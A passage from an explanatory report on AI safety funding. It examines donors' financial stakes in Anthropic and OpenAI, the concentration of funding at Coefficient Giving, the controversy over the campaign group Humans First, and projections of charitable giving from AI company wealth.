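Like Moskovitz, most of the other large funders hold or have held a stake in Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies that safety groups most need to judge. Moskovitz, Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) all invested in Anthropic's 2021 round, and funders linked to that round account for about 65 per cent of the money expected in 2026. Adding the OpenAI Foundation brings the share to about 79 per cent. Some of these funders may have sold their shares since.

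They also share ideas and advisers. Campos and Schiff cite the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and attribute it partly to the rationalists, a community that grew up around LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Coefficient gave Longview early money for its running costs, although it describes Longview's advice as independent. By the bulletin's count, Coefficient employs about 64 per cent of the AI safety staff at the listed funders. New donors who lack time to study the field will often ask the same people for advice.

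Donors who share an investment can still have different priorities. Tallinn's include speed limits for AI, off-switches and committees with veto powers, which would be unlikely to raise Anthropic's share price. He is a real alternative, though a much smaller one, for advocates of strict rules whom Coefficient turns down. In the 2024 discussion, Habryka suggested that if a new donor had more than about $200 million, some of Open Philanthropy's staff should leave and set up a separate organisation for that donor, because otherwise they would still worry about Moskovitz's reputation. By 2026 Habryka was starting his own fund, Lightcone Commons, with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others.

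Adding donors may not satisfy the public. Moskovitz recalled that having FTX as a second big funder hadn't protected his reputation, because outsiders saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

### Humans First

Efforts to reach new supporters can also raise new suspicions. In 2025 Joe Allen, who reported on AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen says they began discussing a new group that summer. In January 2026 Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, also of the center, incorporated what became Humans First, a campaign for stricter AI rules whose staff includes several prominent conservatives.

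The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile account, calls Humans First a "fake grassroots movement". It reports that the group's website described it as a "nonpartisan social movement" but did not mention Zhang and Agarwal, and it traces more than $12 million from Coefficient to the center. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* discusses the group alongside the Bull Moose Project's claim that the wider network hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that Sacks also criticized the group, calling it "a censorship power play" while it was holding a public meeting in a New York church.

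Humans First argues that the center only helped it get started and that its conservatives are sincere. Transformer, citing NBC, reports that the center "incubated" the group and gave it an "initial loan" to repay later. Allen says that people woke up to AI long ago, and that the task now is to alert them to "false narratives, exaggerated narratives, manipulative narratives". Even The Dossier concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who signed a related declaration, may sincerely distrust AI. It says the organisers "didn't build these views" but "harvested them", so it is objecting to the recruitment of people who already agree, which most campaigns do.

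The omission from the website is harder to excuse. If The Dossier described the site accurately, Humans First came close to being a front group in its first months, because visitors could not have learned from it that staff from an effective altruist-funded organisation had created the group, and a loan doesn't change that. One sentence about the center on the website would have pre-empted most of the charge.

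The evidence about its supporters is mixed. Amy Kremer, who co-founded Women for Trump, runs its work with conservatives. But Spitfire News, apparently describing the same New York meeting, reported that the audience leaned liberal and that three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organising. The meeting promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including Anthropic, which is some evidence that the group isn't secretly serving Anthropic.

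The group's policies are another test of its independence. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reported on its "America First AI Policy" that October. AI safety groups often ask for export controls, which Anthropic also supports. They don't usually ask for visa restrictions, and Coefficient has paid for work to help skilled people migrate. Humans First therefore seems to hold some views that its backers' main donor doesn't share. Paying members would be better evidence of independence, as would the group's survival after it repaid the center.

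### Giving from AI company wealth

The largest change in funding may come from people who own shares in AI companies. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10 per cent a year, they would spend $37 billion annually. News reports in September 2026 said that Berger expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, and Stan also treated the figure as Berger's own expectation. But Berger said he had "basically no idea" what the future would bring, because Anthropic's donors are just a lot of individuals.

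The model was based on both companies listing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as Huamani reported, which meets part of that condition. The 10 per cent giving rate is more doubtful. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by the donor consultancy Geneva Global, expects these people, like earlier rich donors, to give at a rate "closer to the floor than the ceiling". American private foundations generally have to spend about 5 per cent of their assets a year, and giving at that rate would halve the total to $18.5 billion. Donor-advised funds have no such minimum.

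Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. If 5 per cent of the $37 billion did, the field would gain about $1.9 billion a year, more than all the funders in the table expected to give in 2026. Coefficient's share would fall from 56 to about 28 per cent if all the new money went through other organisations. But Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and says it and the OpenAI Foundation are the two main organisations likely to receive the new money. If half of the $1.9 billion went through Coefficient, its staff would still direct about 53 per cent of the field's money, though Moskovitz and Tuna would supply a much smaller share of it than they do now.

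The new donors would also share a financial interest. A hundred Anthropic employees who gave equal amounts would count as 100 funders in the formula, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would hurt all of them at once. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A rule that a safety group wants could reduce the group's own future income. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and he is right that it existed long before Anthropic and has many other interests. But that claim would be stronger if Coefficient's new donors sold their shares before funding groups that judge the company, as some may do anyway to spread their risk.
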